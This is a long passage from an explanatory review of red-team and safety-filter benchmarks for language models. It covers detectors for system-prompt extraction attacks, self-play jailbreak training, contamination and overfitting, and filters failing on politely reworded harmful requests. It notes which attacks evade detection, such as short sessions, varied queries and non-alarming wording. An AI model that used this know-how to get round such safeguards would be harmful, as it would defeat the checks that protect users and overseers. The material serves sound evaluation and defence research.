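A leave-one-family-out test trains a detector on every attack family except one, tests it on the omitted family, and repeats this for each family. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four families of attacks that try to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Their detector caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms.

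The detector, AdvGuard, first checks each query by itself. It also links each new query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Attackers who keep rewording the same request produce large groups of linked queries, and a small neural network flags groups that look like attacks. The network's inputs are how similar the linked queries are and how the links are arranged, but not the words themselves.

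The four families generate queries by paraphrasing, optimisation, random mutation or an AI agent, but they all send many related queries, which is the pattern the network detects. Whichever family Nayan and colleagues left out, the network had already learned this pattern from the other three. The test is good evidence that the detector recognises persistent rewording however an attacker produces it. An attack that succeeds within a few queries would be a harder test, because the network analyses only groups of at least 30 queries. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that short sessions and highly varied queries may escape detection.

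The leave-one-out test was also easier than ordinary use because it gave the network ready-made groups of queries, half of them attacks. When the researchers mixed one attack query with every nine harmless ones, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100%, even though these attacks came from the same four families.

A large attack family can also contain little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that in one published collection of jailbreaks, all the prompts from one attack share the same harmful request and differ mainly in the text added to it. A detector could catch the whole family by recognising that request. To test for this, the researchers built a new version with 850 different requests.

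Test scores tend to be lower when whole datasets are left out of training. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fomin trained prompt-injection detectors on 18 datasets. They did worse on a dataset missing from training than on unused items from datasets they had trained on. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work that puts the difference at several points of AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless text. In that work, many of the features the detectors used were shortcuts that identify the dataset rather than the attack. A random split can't expose these shortcuts because they appear in both the training and test data.

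Ordinary models, too, resist some kinds of jailbreak much better than others. In *aiXamine* (2026), the average model scored 47 points higher on its best jailbreak category than on its worst. This gap exaggerates the typical difference between categories because it grows with the number of categories and with noise. But the scores also had an average standard deviation of 17.8 points across categories, so success against one kind of jailbreak is weak evidence of success against another. This was not a training experiment, and some categories may be harder than others.

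These results are compatible with the good transfer in *AttentionSwitch* and AdvGuard if transfer depends on what the training and test families have in common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends publishing the gap between known and novel attacks beside the benchmark score. That gap is informative only if the testers also explain how the novel attacks differ from the known ones, beyond having a different name or coming from a different paper.

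### Attackers and defenders that train together

A defender trained only on fixed attacks may learn to handle little else. To avoid this, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model play both attacker and defender, so that the attacks changed as the defence improved. The attacker rewrote prompts from a sample of 26,000, half of them harmless, from the public dataset WildJailbreak.

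If this game reaches equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing strategy alone, the defender provably gives a safe answer to every prompt, as judged by the model that scores the game. That would amount to a claim of robustness against any attacker, but real training doesn't reach equilibrium. After training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still failed on 37.2% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 74.2% before.

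Most of the evaluation used fixed public prompts. On HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, the same model's ASR fell from 13.1% to 6.4%. HarmBench was not part of the training data, so this is better evidence of transfer than the WildJailbreak result, which used another part of the training dataset. But neither set was adapted to the new defence. Liu and colleagues also ran three attacks that generate prompts during the test. Self-play helped against all three, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the attack. The ASR fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for one and from 17.0% to 10.5% for another, while the strongest, which plans attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

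Training against fixed attacks also transferred, though less than self-play did. The original 14-billion-parameter model failed on 74.2% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, compared with 51.4% for a defender trained against fixed attacks and 27.2% for one trained by self-play. Neither defender had the extra training that preserves conversational quality. On HarmBench's jailbreak prompts, training against fixed attacks lowered the ASR from 13.1% to 8.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two defenders on WildJailbreak to overfitting, since the one trained against fixed attacks had become nearly perfect against those attacks.

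The attackers showed a clearer weakness. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its prompts. A developer who hardened her model against the first attacker would mostly be training it to resist that tactic.

### How validity changes with the amount of reuse

None of these experiments trained the same defence against a red-team benchmark for different numbers of rounds and tested each version on fresh requests. Obidov and colleagues varied the number of training examples, and the average rejection rate rose from 96.6% with 30 examples to 99.1% with 120. That measures the benefit of more data, but not how much a defence overfits when one test is consulted repeatedly. Allouah and Duchi measured how much overfitting different kinds of feedback cause, but on benchmarks of general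 ability.

Gallego comes closest, by tracing three of the programs round by round. Their visible and hidden scores rose and fell together until a shortcut entered the program. After that, the visible score kept rising while hidden performance fell below that of the original program or the answers became wrong. If defences behave similarly, a developer could reuse a benchmark several times without harm and then lose most of its validity in a single round. Three hand-picked examples from another field can't establish that, but they are a reason to test on fresh requests throughout development instead of assuming that validity declines smoothly.

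## Reused benchmarks outside safety compared with fresh data

The most reassuring evidence about reusing benchmarks comes from image recognition and dates from 2019, before developers trained language models on much of the public internet. For almost ten years, researchers had competed on two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tuned their models on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each benchmark in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to see whether the progress was real.

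### Rebuilding two image benchmarks

The new CIFAR-10 test used 2,000 images from the same collection as the originals, labelled by the original instructions. The new ImageNet test used 10,000 photos from the same website as the originals, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers picked out the ones that matched each label. Models from a decade of research were then run on the old and new tests.

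Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. To see what this implies, we can split the reuse gap into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old source) + (true accuracy on the old source − true accuracy on the new source) + (true accuracy on the new source − new score)

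A gap between scores on the old and new tests can come from adaptive overfitting, distribution shift, or chance, which with 10,000 images amounts to about a point. Separating overfitting from shift requires comparing many models. Later models' lead over older ones grew on the fresh images. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Overfitting should have shrunk the lead, because later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the same test.

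A slightly harder test would produce this pattern without any overfitting. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising μ lowers the value inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. The last column of the table shows the amount that would explain each drop.

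| Test | Classifier | Old score | New score | Drop | Shift inside Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

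On CIFAR-10, a single shift of about 0.45 accounts for both the smallest drop in the table and a drop more than four times as large. On ImageNet, the shift is slightly larger for the best model than for the older ones, so the best model's drop may include a point or two of adaptive overfitting.

The new ImageNet test may have been harder than the original despite the careful copying. Recht and colleagues built three versions of it from the same pool of correctly labelled photos, varying only how often workers had picked the photos as examples of their class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the version with the least-picked photos, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most-picked ones. Small choices in collecting the data therefore moved scores by about as much as the drop the researchers were trying to explain.

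They acknowledge that the models' ranking would also have stayed the same if reuse had inflated every score by the same amount. Ruling this out requires old and new test items from exactly the same source.

### Kaggle's hidden test items

Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set and see only their public score during the contest, but the private score determines the final ranking. Because the division is random, there is no distribution shift between the two parts, and the public score minus the private score directly estimates how much reuse inflated the public score.

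Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, 34 of which scored entrants by accuracy. In most of the 34, average accuracy on the public items was within 2 points of average accuracy on the private items. The public average was higher about as often as it was lower, whereas overfitting would make it higher. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions on only 3,171 public items, far more than any worst-case guarantee covers, yet its leading submissions did slightly better on the private items.

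Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data at random, and the other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items and one whose recordings came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation needs more research.

They also found signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, some submissions' public and private scores differed by more than chance predicts. These differences were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, but they were at most about one percentage point.

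Deliberate tuning can do more damage. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in physics data, in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests. It compares the agents with the private rankings because its developers found that human entrants sometimes overfitted to the public ones.

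### Why the harm was mild

One explanation is Blum and Hardt's, that developers respond mainly to clear improvements, though this protects less when a benchmark has many criteria.

A second explanation is that models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. When two models succeed and fail on the same items, a lucky test set raises both scores equally, so luck has little effect on which model scores higher.

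If the ten checkpoints with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10% fail independently on 100 requests, any two agree on 82% of them, and the lowest score averages between 5% and 6%. If any two agree on 95%, the part of each score that varies between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 3, so the lowest score averages between 7% and 8%. Similarity therefore removes nearly half of the inflation.

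For ImageNet, Mania and colleagues calculated that, under the ordinary union bound, researchers could test about 257,000 fixed models and keep every score within one percentage point of its true value. Accounting for the similarity between models quadruples this number. Agreement was even higher, about 97.5%, among CIFAR-10 models from an automated search that used earlier results to choose what to try next.

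The third explanation is the number of possible answers. Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, even though naming one of m classes takes only log₂ m bits. A wrong answer to a yes/no question reveals the right one, but a wrong guess among 1,000 labels rules out only one. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because Roelofs and colleagues found much the same pattern in the 40 Kaggle competitions that used AUC, a measure mostly used for two-class problems.

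Recht and colleagues mention another condition that was easy to take for granted in 2019. Researchers normally trained their models on a fixed training set, and although they tuned on the test images, they didn't train on them.

### Language models that have seen the test

Developers of language models can't count on that separation. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from 12 public Python projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code. Hidden tests, written for the original human fix, then check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives flawed tests and contamination as the two reasons for abandoning it.

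OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for contamination on every problem. GPT-5 was given the human-written fix and had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only in training. For the strongest cases, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. Each of the three models reproduced the human-written fix or the exact problem text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

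The flawed tests made this exposure more useful, because a model near the top of the scale could gain points by remembering the projects rather than by programming better. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests checked for details missing from the bug report. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history.

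This is strong evidence that the models had seen test material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI did not compare the models' scores with scores on fresh problems from the same projects, which would have measured the reuse gap.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where it had found less contamination and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The best score was higher than the estimated share of sound tasks, about 70%, so the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones.

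### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena should be harder to overfit because visitors enter their own prompts, so the test items keep changing. Visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many models privately and publish only the ones they chose. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

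To measure how much a company could benefit from luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. With that much noise, the highest of 27 identical copies would on average rate about 20 points above its true level. Choosing among variants that really differ would raise the rating more, partly because the chosen model would be better. Singh and colleagues also simulated this case, but they report inconsistent gains of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 from twenty.

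Companies whose models appear on Arena collect its prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. They compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
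|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to Arena. Some of the gain could come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of one month's prompts reappeared word for word the next month. But much of it may be a real improvement at answering the kind of prompt Arena users write, and MMLU is a poor test of whether that helps in other conversations. That improvement would carry over to fresh Arena prompts, so a fresh-set check would not flag it. The same problem arises when a defence is trained on one family of attacks.

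Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants there could be with a published lead still counting as evidence. They divide the lead by its standard error to get z. For a single model chosen in advance, z must exceed 1.64 for the lead to count as evidence at the usual 5% level. If the entry is the best of 27 variants, the simplest correction, which assumes nothing about how similar the variants are, raises the threshold to about 2.9.

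They applied this to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead fell short of even the uncorrected threshold, and the median z was 0.17. Only one lead passed the simple correction for 27 variants. Most of the leads were too small to distinguish from chance, but this doesn't mean that anyone hid variants or that the rankings are wrong.

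Similarity between variants reduces the scope for luck here too, but less predictably than with image models. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 variants can offer as much scope for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation between variants of 0.90 when they pooled all test items, but 0.46 for the average score that the leaderboard would use. A small set of maths problems made up 9% of the items but produced 91% of the noise in that average. Their estimate rose to 0.92 when they treated whole subjects in the larger test, rather than single questions, as the random sample. If a red-team score gives ten hazard categories equal weight, categories with only a few requests could likewise produce much of its noise.

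Yang and Chen's guarantee also requires the company to choose all its variants before seeing any results, so it does not cover a developer who creates new variants in response to the scores.

### What carries over to red-team benchmarks

A developer who uses red-team scores only to select checkpoints is in a similar position to a Kaggle entrant. Checkpoints from one training run probably fail on many of the same requests, so picking the one with the lowest ASR should inflate the result less than if their failures were independent. However, none of these studies measured that overlap for refusals. Acting only on clear improvements would also help, but few improvements are clear with 400 requests, and safety teams usually watch several categories at once. The protection that comes from having many classes doesn't apply to yes/no verdicts.

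Test-set size is a bigger concern, because common red-team sets have far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. The reassuring Kaggle results come mostly from much larger test sets, and the competitions with very small ones were among the exceptions.

The image studies support relying on a reused benchmark's rankings more than on its scores. A researcher could use the old ImageNet test to choose between two models, but the published 83% overstated accuracy on the new photos by 11 points. Robustness claims usually depend on the score. If fresh attacks were harder by the same amount as the new ImageNet photos, a shift of about 0.35 inside Φ, a model with an ASR of 2% on the benchmark would fail on about 4.4% of the fresh attacks, even without any overfitting.

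None of the three explanations is a reason to trust a benchmark whose items are in the training data. A developer who trains on the requests can overfit to them without feedback from the score, so it doesn't matter how rarely she responds to the score or how many answers are possible. Similarity between models can even hide the problem. Suppose ten checkpoints have all learned to refuse the benchmark's requests, and each has an ASR of 1% on them and 20% on fresh ones. The checkpoints will agree almost perfectly on the benchmark, and the best score will barely differ from the worst, so the scores will look stable even though each one understates the ASR on fresh requests by 19 points.

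## Public safety benchmarks compared with fresh prompts

Fresh prompts can reveal that a model has only learned a benchmark's requests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters, which are separate models that label a request safe or unsafe before a chatbot answers it. He compared their accuracy on 1,300 public prompts, including JailbreakBench's harmful requests and two collections of jailbreaks, with their accuracy on 145 prompts he created for the study.

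Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest public score and fell furthest, from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the high public scores may come from overfitting or contamination, but acknowledges that his data can't establish the cause. He recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise.

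### Why the drop is hard to interpret

Harmless prompts made up 38% of the public set but 7% of the new one. Most filters rarely flag harmless prompts, so their accuracy would fall on the new set even if they caught harmful prompts equally well in both. The table therefore shows the estimated share of harmful prompts that each filter flagged. The estimates combine Young's published figures and assume that each filter was as accurate on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. The last column uses Recht and colleagues' model of image difficulty to give the shift inside Φ that would explain the change.

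| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful flagged, public | Harmful flagged, new | Shift inside Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% | 1.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% | 1.3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% | 1.1 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% | 0.7 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% | 0.8 |
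| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% | 0.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% | 0.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% | 0.1 |

On harmful prompts alone, LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy hardly changed. Its overall accuracy fell by 26 points mainly because the new set had so few harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy still fell by about 61 points on harmful prompts alone, far more than the new set's margin of error, which Young puts at 8.2 points.

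Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that it is a good filter, since a filter that labelled prompts at random would show no drop. It flagged about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had the next smallest drop, performed similarly.

If the new prompts were simply harder, every filter should show the same shift, as was roughly true for the rebuilt image tests. Here the shifts range from 0 to 1.9, and they are largest for the filters with the best public scores. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would a new set that tests a different skill, because a filter's public score would then predict its new score poorly and the best filters would have the most room to drop.

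The new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. They present requests as security audits, academic research or appeals to customer service, and many look harmless. Examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a request to explain lockpicking for a locksmith's apprenticeship, and a plea for a late refund after a grandmother's death. Young counts a "safe" verdict on such prompts as an error. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, but each filter follows its own developer's policy. If that policy permits safety advice, a "safe" verdict on a request for it is not a sign of overfitting.

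Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) scores the filter both in a strict mode, where this verdict counts as unsafe, and in a loose mode, where it counts as safe. In tests for *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety filter, a smaller Qwen3Guard model labeled 45% of 23,539 social-media posts controversial. Counting those posts as unsafe raised the share of neutral posts it flagged from 7.8% to 46.8%. If Young's scoring treated "controversial" as safe, part of the drop comes from that choice.

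Qwen3Guard's training data could show whether it had seen the public prompts, but *TRACE* (2026), which compares many safety filters, lists the filter's 1.19 million training samples only as in-house data. The Qwen Team collected seed prompts for each category of harm, without naming their source, and had language models write more. For explosives, it told the models to include words such as "bomb" and "TNT". A filter trained on such data could learn to look for alarming words. It would then do well on bluntly worded public benchmarks it had never seen and miss Young's politer prompts, because of distribution shift rather than contamination.

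Publication alone does not make a prompt easy to catch. Across Young's filters, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories, but 57% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023.

### Overlap that audits have found

Developers can search their own training data for test items. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, did this for a small filter trained on 464,092 Russian and English examples. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, checked a corpus of safety-related text they used to train small research models. The developers of the Polish filter also checked their training data.

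| Training data | Safety test | Test items found in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Russian prompt injection | at least 27.1% of 4,417 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% of 1,964 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | S-Eval attacks | 10.0% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| Lu and colleagues' corpus | BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 |
| Lu and colleagues' corpus | XSTest, unsafe half | 3 of 200 |
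| Lu and colleagues' corpus | AdvBench | 2 of 520 |
| Baszta | PL-Guard | 899 of 900 |
| Baszta | PL-Guard, adversarial version | 765 of 900 |

The largest overlaps come from shared sources. Lu and colleagues built their corpus partly from BeaverTails, and Baszta's developers discovered only in the audit that they had imported PL-Guard's test files as training data. AdvBench's low figure comes from one corpus that didn't draw on AdvBench, so it doesn't indicate how much overlap to expect in corpora that did.

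Overlap doesn't always raise a score by much. Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0, and their filter's F1, which combines how many harmful prompts a filter catches with how often its alarms are right, went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. When they also removed items that shared at least half of their wording with the training data, it fell to 0.809. But this method compares the overlapping items with others from the same benchmark. If training on some items had improved the filter's results on the whole benchmark, removing the overlapping ones would leave most of the gain. The method also couldn't have found anything on the Russian prompt-injection set, where the filter missed only four attacks.

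Oblakov and colleagues also kept back 156 Russian dialogues during development and tested the finished filter on them once. It wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two sets they had used to accept or reject changes. As in Young's study, the gap has two possible explanations. Adaptive overfitting is possible because the team hadn't recorded how often it consulted those two sets. But the reserved replies were also unusual, because they continued role-play that jailbreak attempts had started.

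### What each kind of check misses

An exact-match check standardises capitals and spacing, then looks for identical texts. It makes few false matches, except among very short texts such as greetings, but it misses copies that differ by even one word.

An n-gram check looks for shared runs of n consecutive words. One common measure is

containment = (n-grams of the test item that appear in the training text) / (all n-grams of the test item)

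The invented request "Explain how to copy a hotel key card without the owner noticing" has 12 words and therefore five 8-grams. If the training data contains the same request with "company" in place of "hotel", none of the five match, because each includes the changed word. Seven of the ten 3-grams still match. A 13-gram check can't find this request even if the training data contains an exact copy. Red-team requests are often this short, so a check designed for long documents can miss them.

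Short n-grams can flag unrelated texts as overlapping. In an audit of two safety tests for AI agents, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found that they matched on common words, while overlap fell to zero with ten-word n-grams. The absence of ten-word matches rules out long verbatim copies but not rewordings. Oblakov and colleagues first matched runs of four characters but abandoned the rule because it removed more than 90% of the candidate training examples.

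*K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a family of open language models, describes a search for overlap that uses 8-grams, gives rare ones more weight and requires closer matches for short items. The paper states that this search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Translation can hide a large overlap. Oblakov and colleagues' prompt-injection test has the same items in English and Russian, but the scan found an overlap of 0.07% for the English version and 27.1% for the Russian.

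An embedding check turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. This can find paraphrases, but someone has to choose the score above which two texts count as too similar. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a filter for AI agents, reports that at least 99.7% of its test instructions scored below 0.90 against their nearest training example. It also cautions that similarity can't show whether an overlap affected performance. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a method between exact matching and embedding checks, which matches phrases whose words are similar rather than identical, and lists 36 benchmark items that only this softer search flagged.

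Checks of wording can miss nearly all the reworded benchmark items in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of an open model, Olmo 3, for items that pose the same task as a benchmark item in different words. They used embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them, because only 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates. Every task in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, had at least one duplicate. Seven standard decontamination methods combined removed 0.57% of these duplicates.

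Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models on copies of half a benchmark and tested them on both halves. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training copies | Gain, half used in training | Gain, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | exact or reworded | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | reworded | 2 | 7 |

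Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed the same. The models had evidently learned something specific to each benchmark that also helped with its unseen items. A fresh set written to the same instructions would probably not reveal this, as with the models trained on Arena prompts. Refusal may not behave like reasoning or programming, but a filter that learns the HarmBench writers' phrasing would have the same problem.

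### Near-copies within a benchmark

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, used embeddings to measure how much AdvBench's requests repeat one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, about 89% of the requests had a match, compared with 16% of HarmBench's standard requests and just over 6% of a sample of school maths problems as large as AdvBench. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a near-identical match at 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99. For their own experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies at 0.9, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520.

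To see what this does to the margin of error, suppose the requests fall into groups of sizes m₁, m₂ and so on, and a model treats all the requests in a group alike. The groups are then the independent draws, and large groups count for more. Hoeffding's inequality still holds if we replace n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ mⱼ)² / Σ mⱼ²

If AdvBench's 207 groups were all about the same size, n_eff would be about 207, and the half-width of the 95% interval would rise from 6.0 to 9.4 points. Uneven groups would widen the interval further. In a hypothetical split of the same 520 requests into 207 groups, where 140 groups have one request each, 66 have five, and one has 50, n_eff is only 63 and the half-width is 17 points.

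Models don't treat near-copies exactly alike, so these figures are pessimistic for the group sizes given. If all groups have m requests and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the sampling variance matches that of a test with

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent requests. With an average of 2.5 requests per group and ρ = 0.5, AdvBench would be worth about 300.

Near-copies also undermine random splits. If researchers train on a random half of AdvBench and test on the other, a request with one near-copy has about an even chance of being separated from it. Since over 45% of the requests have at least one near-copy, more than a fifth of the test half would have one in the training half. Researchers can prevent this by keeping each group of near-copies together in one half.

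Golchin and Wetter also found that models' refusals on these benchmarks depend heavily on overtly alarming wording, so the scores make the models look safer than they are against harmful requests without such wording.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

To separate overfitting from shift, researchers need a fresh set that matches the original in kind and difficulty, and models that differ in whether they have seen the original. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, worked out how to build such a set for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote new questions for one of its categories by hand, modelling each on an original, and accepted the set only after it had passed four tests:

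1. Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on the old and new questions.
2. The embeddings of the two sets were similar.
3. A language model trained to tell old questions from new ones was right 53.7% of the time, close to chance.
4. People who had to pick the one new question out of three were right 31.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, and some scored as much as 16 points higher on the original questions than on the new ones. Passing the four tests doesn't prove that the sets were equally hard, since the difficulty comparison had an error of 7 to 8 points for two of the three older models. They also had to leave out the questions that TruthfulQA's developers had selected because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. Attack prompts optimised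 against a retired model would pose the same problem.

A fresh set for HarmBench would draw on the same company policies and categories as the original and use the same judge. Its prompts should not be chosen by how well they fool current filters, because that would make the set harder. Filters that predate HarmBench could be used to compare the difficulty of the two sets, but only if they catch enough harmful prompts. In Young's study, a community version of a 7B Llama Guard flagged only 4.5% of harmful prompts, which is too few to show which of two sets is harder.

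Researchers can expose a model to a benchmark more easily than they can document past exposure. *TRACE* names the datasets behind WildGuard and one of the Nemotron filters, so researchers could search those for benchmark prompts, but a search can miss reworded ones. A more reliable method is to train two copies of one model, identical except that only one sees the benchmark. Lu and colleagues did something close to this. They trained copies of one model on different final batches of text, one of which came from the corpus that overlapped with BeaverTails. However, they were studying a different question and removed the overlapping prompts from their main results.

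Suppose two such filters produce these invented results:

| Filter | Missed, original set | Missed, fresh set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the benchmark in training | 3% | 20% | 17 points |
| Did not see it | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

The second filter can't have overfitted to the benchmark, so its 8-point drop measures how much harder the fresh set is. The other 9 points of the first filter's drop are the effect of exposure. Subtraction works here because the two filters do equally well on the fresh set. If one were much stronger, the same increase in difficulty could lower their scores by different amounts, and the researchers would have to compare shifts in the argument of Φ instead.

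A third set, from a different safety benchmark, would detect the kind of gain that Spiesberger and colleagues found. If the filter trained on the original benchmark did better than the matching filter trained without it on the fresh set but not on the third, it would have learned that benchmark's style rather than a general skill.

This takes more prompts than most studies use. If the four results were independent, the margin of error on the 9 points would be about 9 points with 200 distinct requests in each set, and between 6 and 7 with 400. Young's 135 new harmful prompts were enough to detect a drop as large as Qwen3Guard-8B's, but they would be too few to divide a 17-point drop between its causes, even with the right pair of filters.

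## What developers and evaluators now hold out

Outsiders can't train two copies of a commercial chatbot, one that has seen a benchmark and one that hasn't, so they have to judge a robustness claim by what the developer kept out of training, who controls the test and how often anyone has used it. Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found.

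### OpenAI's harder conversations

OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it would soon stop publishing results for its standard set of forbidden requests. Recent models handled the set almost perfectly, so it no longer showed whether a new model was safer than the last. Scores on a test with known jailbreaks were also near the maximum, with GPT-5's reasoning version avoiding unsafe answers at least 99.5% of the time in each of four categories.

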